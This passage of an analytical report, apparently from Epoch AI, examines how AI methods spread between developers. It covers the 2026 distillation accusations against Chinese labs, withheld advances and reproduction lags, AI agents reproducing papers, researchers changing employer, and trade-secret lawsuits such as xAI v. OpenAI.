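Epoch AI's overall estimate of a several-fold saving relies on weaker comparisons. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as much training text, but distillation was only one part of its training. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, though the mini model does much worse on some tests. These comparisons measure differences in training text and model size, neither of which translates directly into compute.

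Distillation transfers a model's behaviour without revealing the method that produced it. A student model trained on R1's solutions learns to check its work, but its developer doesn't learn how DeepSeek rewarded R1, how large the starting model had to be, or which approaches failed. To keep up with the next teacher model, the developer must collect that model's answers too. Epoch AI also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that a model usually needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many different settings.

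Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude, Anthropic's model, to grade answers against written criteria. A developer can use grades from a stronger model as rewards in subjects where no program can check the answer. The developer would still need to know how to run the training, but the stronger model would do the grading, which is one of the hardest parts.

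### The accusations of 2026

Distillation is often legitimate. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics often distil commercial models in their research. The dispute is about companies that distil another developer's models on a large scale, without permission, to build a competing product.

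On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges, against its terms of service. It said they mainly wanted Claude's skills in programming, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarises further figures that Anthropic published in September. The two sets of figures cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable.

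| Company accused | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

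DeepSeek's February figure is less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1, which suggests a limited contribution. MiniMax's figure is much larger. Epoch AI, guessing 10,000 tokens per exchange, estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times the size of the R1 set. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. If so, a competitor can begin copying a new model's behaviour almost as soon as it is released.

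Outsiders cannot check these claims because Anthropic has not published its records. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also has an interest in making these claims, since it competes with the companies and supports restrictions on exporting chips to China. Independent evidence is weak. Comparisons of the words that models overuse suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on output from OpenAI's models to output from Google's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much to trust this, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's output.

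In July the White House official Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. According to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, Moonshot replied that K3's gains came from its own changes to the architecture.

The dates limit how much distillation could explain. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access to Fable 5, it had about five weeks, enough to collect the model's answers and use them in post-training. But pre-training DeepSeek-V3, a smaller model than K3, took 54 days. Moonshot must therefore have designed K3 and done most of its pre-training before it could have used Fable 5, so both sides' accounts could be partly true.

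China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations and argued that developers in both countries commonly use distillation, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

In April a White House memo described "industrial-scale" Chinese campaigns to steal AI secrets. Kratsios said the resulting models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then cabled diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets,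 intel agencies warn* (2026).

The US government was slower to impose penalties. After the accusation against Moonshot, the Treasury Secretary said that sanctions and a trade blacklist were possible. An official committee had approved adding DeepSeek to that blacklist in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid a dispute with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026).

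Technical defences may have had more effect. In October Anthropic said that, in early results, its safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%. The following month The Business Times, citing one unnamed person, reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The person said Z.ai had then hoped to release the model by the end of the year. If this account is right, the safeguards contributed to a delay of perhaps one or two months. The same person expected new American limits on overseas computing to push the release into 2027, so losing compute may delay Z.ai more than losing Claude's answers.

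### Four withheld advances

The table lists advances that a company demonstrated without publishing the full method.

| Advance | First shown | Matched by | Lag | Could compute explain the match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal mathematics | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google, July 2025 | 2 days | Unknown |
| Gold-medal mathematics | OpenAI, July 2025 | DeepSeek, November 2025 | 4 months | Probably not |
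| GPT-4's general ability | OpenAI, March 2023 | Google, December 2023 | 9 months | Yes |
| GPT-4's general ability | OpenAI, March 2023 | Meta, July 2024 | 16 months | Yes |
| Million-token context | Google, February 2024 | MiniMax, January 2025 | 11 months | Only partly |
| Million-token context | Google, February 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | 14 months | Only partly |
| Large jump in hacking ability | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2026 | Weeks | Possibly |

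In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contest asks for proofs, which are much harder to mark automatically than the single-number answers that R1 had learned to produce. OpenAI said it had used general-purpose reinforcement learning and given the model more compute for thinking. Google said its model explored several lines of reasoning at once. The announcements came two days apart because both companies had their systems ready for the contest.

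DeepSeek matched the result on 27 November with DeepSeekMath-V2, and published the weights and the method. It trained one model to mark proofs and point out their mistakes. It then trained another to write proofs that would get high marks, and rewarded it for assessing its own proofs accurately. For each of the hardest problems, the system wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and improved the best over up to 16 rounds.

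DeepSeek has much less compute than OpenAI or Google, so compute is unlikely to explain how it caught up. But its result is weaker evidence because it arranged the marking itself and the problems had been public for four months. Publicly available models may also have been closer to gold-medal level than they seemed. Days after the contest, Huang and Yang reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that this publicly available Google model solved five problems when it repeatedly checked and corrected its proofs, with brief hints on some problems.

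When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training details from the technical report, citing competition and safety. Within four months the programmer George Hotz and then the research firm SemiAnalysis had described it as a mixture-of-experts model, though OpenAI has never confirmed that design. SemiAnalysis reported about 1.8 trillion weights, with some 280 billion active for each token, and 13 trillion tokens of training text. The 6ND rule (six times the active weights times the training tokens) puts the training compute at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the firm's own figure.

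Rivals did not need this information to catch up. Google had published a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights in 2021, so the general idea was already public. In December 2023 Google announced Gemini Ultra, which matched or beat GPT-4 in most of Google's own tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B caught up in July 2024 with an ordinary dense design and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than twice the compute reported for GPT-4, though Meta also had better data and another two years of published research.

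OpenAI's lead was also longer than the lag, because it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Measured from the end of training, its lead over Gemini Ultra was about 16 months.

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024. It could take in a million tokens at once, several times more than its main competitors, and Google did not explain how. But at least one method for handling inputs that long was already public. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had described Ring Attention in October 2023. It splits a long text among many chips and passes the stored keys and values from one chip to the next. Two days before Google's announcement, members of the same group posted a small model that could also handle a million tokens.

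Large commercial models took longer, probably because of the cost. In a model shaped like DeepSeek-V3, a million tokens would need about 4 terabytes of memory with standard attention, or 70 gigabytes with latent attention. MiniMax reached this length in January 2025 with a different kind of attention, whose computing needs grow much more slowly as the text gets longer. OpenAI offered a million tokens in April 2025. It had more compute than MiniMax and could read the same papers, so it probably waited for business reasons. We still can't tell whether anyone has found Google's method.

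In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both showed unusually large jumps in hacking ability within the same month. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and a few weeks was too little time to train a rival from scratch. OpenAI must therefore have been working on GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic's announcement. Two companies that follow similar research and have similar amounts of compute can reach the same ability at about the same time without learning from each other.

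### Systems that nobody can buy

A company can keep most of these clues from its rivals by not selling the system. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, so rivals could confirm the mathematics without trusting OpenAI, which gave them good evidence of what such a system can produce.

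Rivals can learn much less from the manuscripts about how the model works. They cannot question the model, time its answers or see a price. A finished proof does not show how many attempts failed, how much compute the search used, or how much people helped. Rivals also cannot easily distil the model from the manuscripts. Even at 20,000 tokens each, the 722 manuscripts would total about 14 million tokens, less than half a per cent of the set that DeepSeek used to distil R1.

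A developer could reveal still less by describing results without the method, as Isomorphic Labs did with its drug-design system, or by announcing nothing. It might then use the system only for its own research or to improve its products, and rivals would see faster progress without knowing the cause. Epoch AI points out that leading companies could also limit distillation by keeping their best models for themselves or chosen customers. They would lose sales, so they have more reason to do this when a system is worth more to them in private use.

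### Secrets that cannot be counted

Any list of withheld advances leaves out those that are still secret, which makes secrecy look shorter than it is. Suppose companies made ten secret discoveries two years ago. Rivals have matched four of them, after 4, 6, 8 and 10 months, and the other six remain exclusive. An outsider who knows only about the four would calculate an average of seven months. But the other six have already lasted 24 months each, so the average for all ten is at least

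(4 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 6 × 24) / 10 = 17.2 months,

and it will rise for as long as any of them stays secret.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, but they can correct for it because they know how many patients there are and how long each has survived so far. Outsiders have no such records for secret AI methods, some of which may be in widely used products and others in systems that no one outside the company has heard of.

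The list is also biased towards advances that people can easily test. Anyone can see that a model solves olympiad problems or reads a million tokens. If a company finds a way to train the same model for a third of the cost, the only visible sign may be higher profits, so its rivals would not know there was anything to match.

The dates can make a method look exclusive for longer than it was. A rival may have the method for months before it releases a product, or may know how to match an advance but decide that it isn't worth the money, as OpenAI perhaps did with long contexts. But the dates show only how long a company was alone in offering an ability, and its method may have stayed exclusive for much longer.

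## What slows a developer who already knows the method?

A developer that has learned a rival's method still has to write the code, find out why early attempts fail, run experiments to choose the settings, carry out the final training run and test the result. OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Meta spent 78 days on the project up to the end of training, including 33 days on the training run itself.

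| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From GPT-3's publication to the start of Meta's project | 16 to 17 months |
| Preparation and experiments | 45 days |
| Final training run | 33 days |
| Evaluation, writing and release | About 4 months |

Meta finished training OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, less than three months after starting the project. Most of the two years between the two models passed before Meta started, so a long reproduction time can simply mean that a company was slow to decide that a copy was worth making.

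### What the GPT-3 case studies found

These figures are based on estimates by Ben Cottier, whose GPT-3 case studies for Rethink Priorities were probably the first systematic history of how a type of language model spread. Cottier covered nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required a dense text-predicting network trained with at least 10²³ FLOP. The other two were weaker models that interested him for other reasons.

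He defined replication more strictly, requiring the developer to train the same design from scratch and come within 2% of the original's test scores. The only successful attempt he knew of was OPT-175B, which came 23 months after GPT-3's paper. It was also the first model as good as GPT-3 whose weights outsiders could obtain, since they could not get those of DeepMind's earlier Gopher.

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
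|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including trial and error | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Part of the fall in cost came from better chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Meta could also use published advice and free software that did not exist when OpenAI built GPT-3.

The main obstacle was compute, which Cottier estimated cost an average project of this kind 16 times as much as salaries, with a 90% range of 3 to 81. Skill and money could partly replace each other. A developer with about $2 million for compute would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven AI companies had. With $10 million, it could have afforded some failed runs, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

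Cottier ranked publicity first among the things that helped followers. Interest in GPT-3 rose sharply some time after the paper came out, when people began to show on Twitter what it could do. A DeepMind researcher told him that colleagues had already started building larger language models, but that GPT-3 further motivated the organisation. Cottier ranked donated compute second. The cloud company CoreWeave let EleutherAI use its chips for free because it wanted someone to test them, and French research agencies gave €3 million of computing to BLOOM.

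Shared code came third. OpenAI did not release the software it had used to train GPT-3, so others had to write their own. Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a program for training a language model across many chips, and parts of it were used to train OPT-175B, BLOOM and EleutherAI's models. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, said that a high-school student could do it with Megatron and enough money. One of EleutherAI's developers found the program frustrating and slow to adapt, though very fast once it ran.

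Several of these findings are dated. In November 2022 Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3. Two years later anyone could download DeepSeek-V3, which took about eleven times as much compute to train as GPT-3 but cost less than half as much for the final run. V3 would not count as GPT-3-like, because the definition covers only dense models and V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Cottier also found that a lack of algorithmic insights had not held followers back much, since most insights were public. He gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers would publish less in future, and they did, so rivals can no longer count on reading about the most important methods. His conclusion about compute has held up better, and Epoch AI reached much the same one in 2026.

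### Tacit knowledge

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None of them got one working from published papers alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one. Collins concluded that those people had tacit knowledge, some of which they could not have written down because they did not realise they had it.

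Software should be easier to reproduce than a laser, because anyone with the files can copy a program exactly, including the tricks its programmers never thought to mention. If DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2's training code, OpenFold's researchers could have checked how it capped the error instead of working out why their training runs stalled. Without the code, reproducing a machine learning method is more like building a laser. One long-running effort, cited in *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), reproduced only 162 of 255 papers without using the original code.

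But having the code is often not enough. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites a study in which researchers tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers with open code and data, and succeeded with only a quarter. A program's results depend on the chips, the data and the versions of other software it uses. The released files may also differ from the paper. In seven of the 100 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues used to test AI agents, the released model had a different setting from the published one.

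Large training runs require another kind of tacit knowledge, the experience to see what has gone wrong and decide whether to stop. Developers can't get this experience from code, although a rival with the original code and weights can at least compare its own system with them at every step. A rival that worked out a secret method from a product would have neither the code nor the weights to compare against.

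### Gains that appear only at scale

A developer can also implement a method correctly but see little benefit when using a small amount of compute, because some methods save a larger share of compute as the amount used grows. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the networks that most language models used before the transformer. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

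This happens when the error falls at different rates. Suppose that, above some unavoidable minimum, the error of the old method is aC^(−α) and that of the new method is bC^(−β), where C is compute. The new method then matches the old one with f(C) times less compute, where

f(C) = kC^(1 − α/β)

and k is a constant. If α is 0.08 and β is 0.10, to take invented values, the saving grows in proportion to C^0.2. A small developer that tries the new method at 10¹⁸ FLOP might find that it needs 25% more compute than the old one (f = 0.8) and sensibly drop it. At 10²⁵ FLOP the same method would cut compute twentyfold.

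Most improvements since 2017 do not depend on scale like this. Gundlach and colleagues removed several of them from a modern transformer, including newer ways of encoding word positions and of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Each had saved less than half the compute, and their combined benefit was about the same at every size tested. The benefits did grow with scale for the transformer and for the finding that models should train on more text. These two advances account for 88% of the efficiency gain the paper reconstructs for 2023, measured in logarithms. The total gain is 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023's notable models but might be about twentyfold at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

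The large figures are much less certain than the small ones, because the biggest network in these experiments had 29 million weights and the researchers extrapolated far beyond that to the scale of 2023 models. They also point out that far fewer people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

If the pattern holds, a small developer can't always tell which of the leaders' methods are worth copying, and it benefits less from the ones it does copy.

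### The cost of finding out what works

A follower should be able to skip many of the leader's experiments and so use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai published their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses those figures to compare them with OpenAI.

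| Company | Period | Spending on compute for R&D | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax fits the expectation, but Z.ai hardly does. Even MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and it falls to about 12% without the company's video models. Some of the remaining money paid for generating training data and for models that the companies never released, rather than for experiments.

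With only three companies and wide margins of error, we can't say how much experimentation copying saves. But both followers clearly still spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. One likely reason is that a copied method has to work with the company's other methods. Z.ai had DeepSeek's full description of latent attention, but still had to change how it applied Muon before latent attention and Muon worked well together.

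### Can AI agents do the work?

AI agents, models that can write and run programs by themselves, may shorten several of these steps. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. They worked with the papers' authors to divide the tasks into 8,316 small requirements, and scored each attempt by the weighted share it met. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

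A year later the scores were somewhat higher. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) reported 33.7% for a team of agents built on Z.ai's GLM-5. The agents kept their plans, results and failures in shared files so that one agent could continue where another had stopped. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own programming tool scored 29.5%, ranging from 1.5% on one paper to 57% on another. A different model graded these attempts, so the scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2025.

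Newer models may do much better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that an older model's score is weak evidence of how its successors will perform, and notes that the best result on a set of machine-learning competitions rose from 17% to 64% in 16 months.

Salunkhe and colleagues ran a stricter test in 2026, in which an agent had to reproduce one particular result from each of 100 recent papers. The best agent for each kind of task succeeded on 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code. Failed attempts used only 29% of their compute allowance on average, so compute was not the problem. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 attempts, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so it probably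 understates what the best agents can do.

People working with agents did no better at reproducing whole papers. In a public challenge that Abid (2026) describes in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 (12%), and separate teams reached conflicting results on 242. Many participants had little time or compute for each paper, so the challenge is weak evidence of what a determined company could do.

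*PAPERBENCHX* (UniPat AI, 2026) set agents 93 tasks from fields outside machine learning, such as chemistry and optics. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, fully reproduced 13, the most of any agent. Average scores for partial work ranged from 28% for the weakest agent to 59% for the strongest. The agents often built and ran a simulation but failed to show that its results supported the original paper's claim.

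### Who gains most from these agents?

Developers without access to the best models can already use cheap agents to write a first version of a published method. Salunkhe and colleagues spent $66 per successful reproduction, and their strongest agent was an open-weight DeepSeek model. The agents built on GLM-5 beat GPT-5.5 at about a third of the cost per paper.

Finding out why that version doesn't work seems to depend more on the quality of the model. In tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, the two stronger agents were more likely than the two weaker ones to check a new implementation. Leading companies can also use models they have not released, and can run more copies of them. Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap within a few years, even if the difference in compute stays the same. So agents probably shorten reproduction time for everyone, but most for leading companies, which could then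 copy a smaller rival's discovery especially quickly.

### If training needed little compute

An efficient learning algorithm would remove the largest obstacle that Cottier found. At mid-range values of the chip speeds and prices that Denain and Wu assume, a run of 10²³ FLOP would take 1,000 chips about five days and cost around $260,000. A rival could repeat the run dozens of times with different settings for less than one large training run costs today. It would no longer need donated compute, or have to be as cautious as a company that can afford only one attempt.

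Small developers could also test the method at full size instead of guessing whether it improves with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past methods may have favoured large scale because companies were enlarging their models and looked for methods that suited larger models. If so, methods that work well with little compute may look rare in the record gathered by Gundlach and colleagues only because few people had reason to look for them.

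The rival would still have to understand the method, implement it correctly and notice its own mistakes. AlphaFold 2 was cheap to train, yet reproducing it as OpenFold took eleven months, even with a full description of the method. Agents could help more with models this cheap to train than with frontier models, because they could run many complete attempts in parallel. In the largest experiments that Salunkhe and colleagues set, which allowed 96 chip-hours (about 10²⁰ FLOP), agents succeeded in only one of 48 attempts and left 94% of the compute unused.

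## How much do researchers carry with them when they change employer?

A developer that can't get a rival's method to work can hire someone who has already done it. An engineer who had trained AlphaFold 2, for example, could probably have quickly told OpenFold's researchers why their training runs stalled. Many AI researchers changed employer in 2025 and 2026, but it is far harder to show how much their knowledge helped the companies that hired them.

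### What a researcher may take

Researchers who leave a company may use their general skills and experience anywhere, including their ability to read a training curve, write efficient code and judge which experiments are worth running. They may not take trade secrets, which American law defines as information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, gives unpublished source code, proprietary training data and new architecture choices as examples. Information that is generally known in the field or easy to find out does not qualify.

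Knowledge of what failed is harder to classify. Before DeepSeek published its paper on R1, its researchers knew that tree search had not worked for them. If one of them had joined a rival and advised against tree search, it would have been hard to say whether they were exercising good judgement or disclosing confidential information. A list of the exact experiments and their results would look much more like a trade secret.

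Researchers can take ideas to a new employer from memory, without leaving the record that copying files usually leaves. A researcher could have moved to a new job knowing DeepMind's finding about training smaller models on more text, without taking any documents. Researchers may not even remember whether they first came across an idea at work, in a paper or in conversation with a friend.

### Who moved where

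Meta began the latest round of hiring in the summer of 2025, while staffing a new group called Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg often made offers in person to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* reported that some of the deals were worth at least $100 million.

A year later Google was losing well-known researchers. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had left Google in 2021 to start Character.AI, and the company had paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back as joint leader of its Gemini models. On 18 June 2026, less than two years after his return, he announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to TMTPost's *Two legends lost in three days* (2026). The next day John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, announced his move to Anthropic. Two researchers who had worked with him, Jonas Adler and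 Alexander Pritzel, were to follow him, according to The Insider's *Two more key AI researchers move from Google to Anthropic*, which cited Bloomberg.

Other researchers have left to found companies. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI's former technology chief later founded Thinking Machines, and its former chief scientist founded Safe Superintelligence. Both of these newer companies have since lost people to larger ones. Exame's *Joining Anthropic has become a passport to the millionaires' club* (2026) says that Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, and that she reportedly went back to OpenAI. Meta hired Safe Superintelligence's chief executive. People who return to a former employer can bring back what they learned elsewhere, so a company does not always permanently lose the knowledge of those who leave to found another.

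The venture-capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured how many of the people hired in the previous two years had stayed. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the data company Zeki comparing the number of researchers and advanced engineers joining each company with the number leaving.

| Company | Recent hires who stayed (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
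| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. The ratio also drops when a company hires more slowly, so the fall does not necessarily mean that people became six times as likely to leave. Anthropic's high figure likewise partly reflects its rapid growth.

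SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. For moves between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Most of these moves were therefore between companies that already had a great deal of compute.

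Some researchers have moved from leading developers to poorer ones, such as from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but Epoch AI doubts that job moves favour followers overall. It estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and still earn about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there.

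Exame reports that, besides money, researchers want compute, influence over what the company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. According to The Insider, Google had moved computing resources from Shazeer's project to a team in London shortly before he announced his departure.

### Did the hiring companies catch up?

Meta's hiring should be a good test because it was fast and large, but in April 2026 Epoch AI still considered its effect an open question, and by August several of the expensive recruits had left. Even if Meta had quickly produced a leading model, it would be hard to know how much the recruits' knowledge had contributed, since Meta was also spending heavily on compute.

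Google's experience is no easier to interpret. After Shazeer returned, the company's work on Gemini didn't speed up until late 2025, and The Insider attributes the speed-up to stronger models and Google's own chips. Shazeer may have contributed a lot to those models, but thousands of other Google engineers also worked on them, and nobody can say how the others would have done without him.

Anthropic's founders built a leading company after leaving OpenAI, although it took them about two years to release Claude to the public. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Anthropic and OpenAI later used their compute about equally well, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a large difference. If they did, former OpenAI staff may have taken its methods with them, or both companies may have read the same papers or made similar discoveries.

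The clearest evidence on timing comes from a lawsuit over self-driving cars. WeRide accused two former executives of copying its source code and starting a rival company, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide demonstrated driving abilities that WeRide's expert said it could not have developed independently in that time. A federal court in California found this persuasive enough to grant a preliminary injunction in 2019. If the allegations were right, a departing employee who takes the code can save a new company months of work or more. Someone relying on memory alone would presumably need longer.

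### Non-competes and waiting periods

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce such agreements. Its courts also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which an employer can argue that a former employee in a similar new job is bound to use its secrets. Beck Reed Riden traces this to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, a 2002 case in which the court reasoned that the doctrine would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes.

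In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements helped to explain why Silicon Valley overtook the technology companies around Route 128 near Boston. Massachusetts enforced these agreements, so its engineers could not move as freely or take their knowledge with them. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of this argument in 2006 with American survey data. They found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Mobility in the industry was also high elsewhere in California, as Gilson's theory predicts, but they did not find the same pattern in other Californian industries.

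The study measured job changes, not what people passed on to their new employers. California also differs from other states in many ways besides its law, and in most industries the law seems to have made little difference to how often people moved. The evidence supports the claim that people in the computer industry move more freely in California, but it doesn't show how much sooner a method spreads as a result.

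In Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, companies can enforce reasonable non-competes. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was using them to keep some departing staff from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay. According to Bloomberg's sources, a non-compete prevented Jumper from starting at Anthropic before 2027, at least six months after he announced his move. That wait is longer than the four-month lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones in early 2026.

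A waiting period protects a method only if nobody else takes it to a rival first. Colleagues in California who know the method can leave and join a rival the next day. They still have a duty to keep trade secrets, as Jumper does during his waiting period, but the company has to rely on them to honor it.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Such limits could make it harder for foreign companies to recruit Chinese staff, but would not stop researchers from moving between Chinese companies.

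### What happened in court

Companies can't use non-competes in California, so they have turned to trade-secret law. xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, in August 2025 after he accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had uploaded its entire source code to a personal account. It also said he had admitted in writing, with a lawyer present, to taking secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

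On 2 September Judge Rita Lin issued an *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from doing any generative-AI work for a competitor, or discussing the subject with a competitor's staff, until xAI confirmed that its confidential information had been deleted. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer. The order could remove files from Li's devices, but he would still have whatever he remembered. By June 2026 he had invoked his right against self-incrimination when asked whether he had shared any of xAI's secrets with OpenAI.

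xAI also sued OpenAI, which had hired eight of its engineers and executives within a short time. Judge Lin dismissed this case in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did but not any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI tried again with new allegations about a presentation that Li gave while applying for the job. It said his slides covered the training recipes for its Grok 4 model, which recipes had worked best, and the problems xAI had run into.

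The judge dismissed the new complaint in June (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*). She held that asking candidates about their past work is a routine part of hiring, and that xAI had not alleged enough to suggest that OpenAI's interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing trade secrets. The first slide was marked "confidential", but Li might not have shown it, and the interviewers could have thought the marking referred to his own agreement to keep the job application private. She also ruled that even if Li did reveal secrets, OpenAI would not have acquired them unlawfully just by listening.

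Judge Lin contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company received a technical report with its competitor's name and "Internal Only" on the cover. A method explained aloud in an interview has no such label. She ruled that xAI's allegations were too weak to proceed, without deciding whether Li passed on any secrets or whether OpenAI used them. xAI appealed in July 2026, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

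If xAI wins the appeal, it will still have to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. In ordinary software cases, finding the same odd mistakes in two programs can be evidence that somebody copied the code. Copying is harder to prove with AI models, according to Beck Reed Riden, because developers can't fully explain how their own models work and so may be unable to trace an ability to one piece of training code. Courts also treat suspiciously fast progress as evidence of copying, but AI companies release better models all the time.

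Apple has made more headway in a case about hardware. It sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that former employees had given OpenAI information about product designs, manufacturing and suppliers. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, and OpenAI agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. OpenAI must also have 14 employees' devices copied. It denies the allegations and countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of obtaining secrets from an employee who had worked at OpenAI for six months before returning to Apple. OpenAI says 400 people have left Apple to join it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*.

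### Does inside knowledge go stale?

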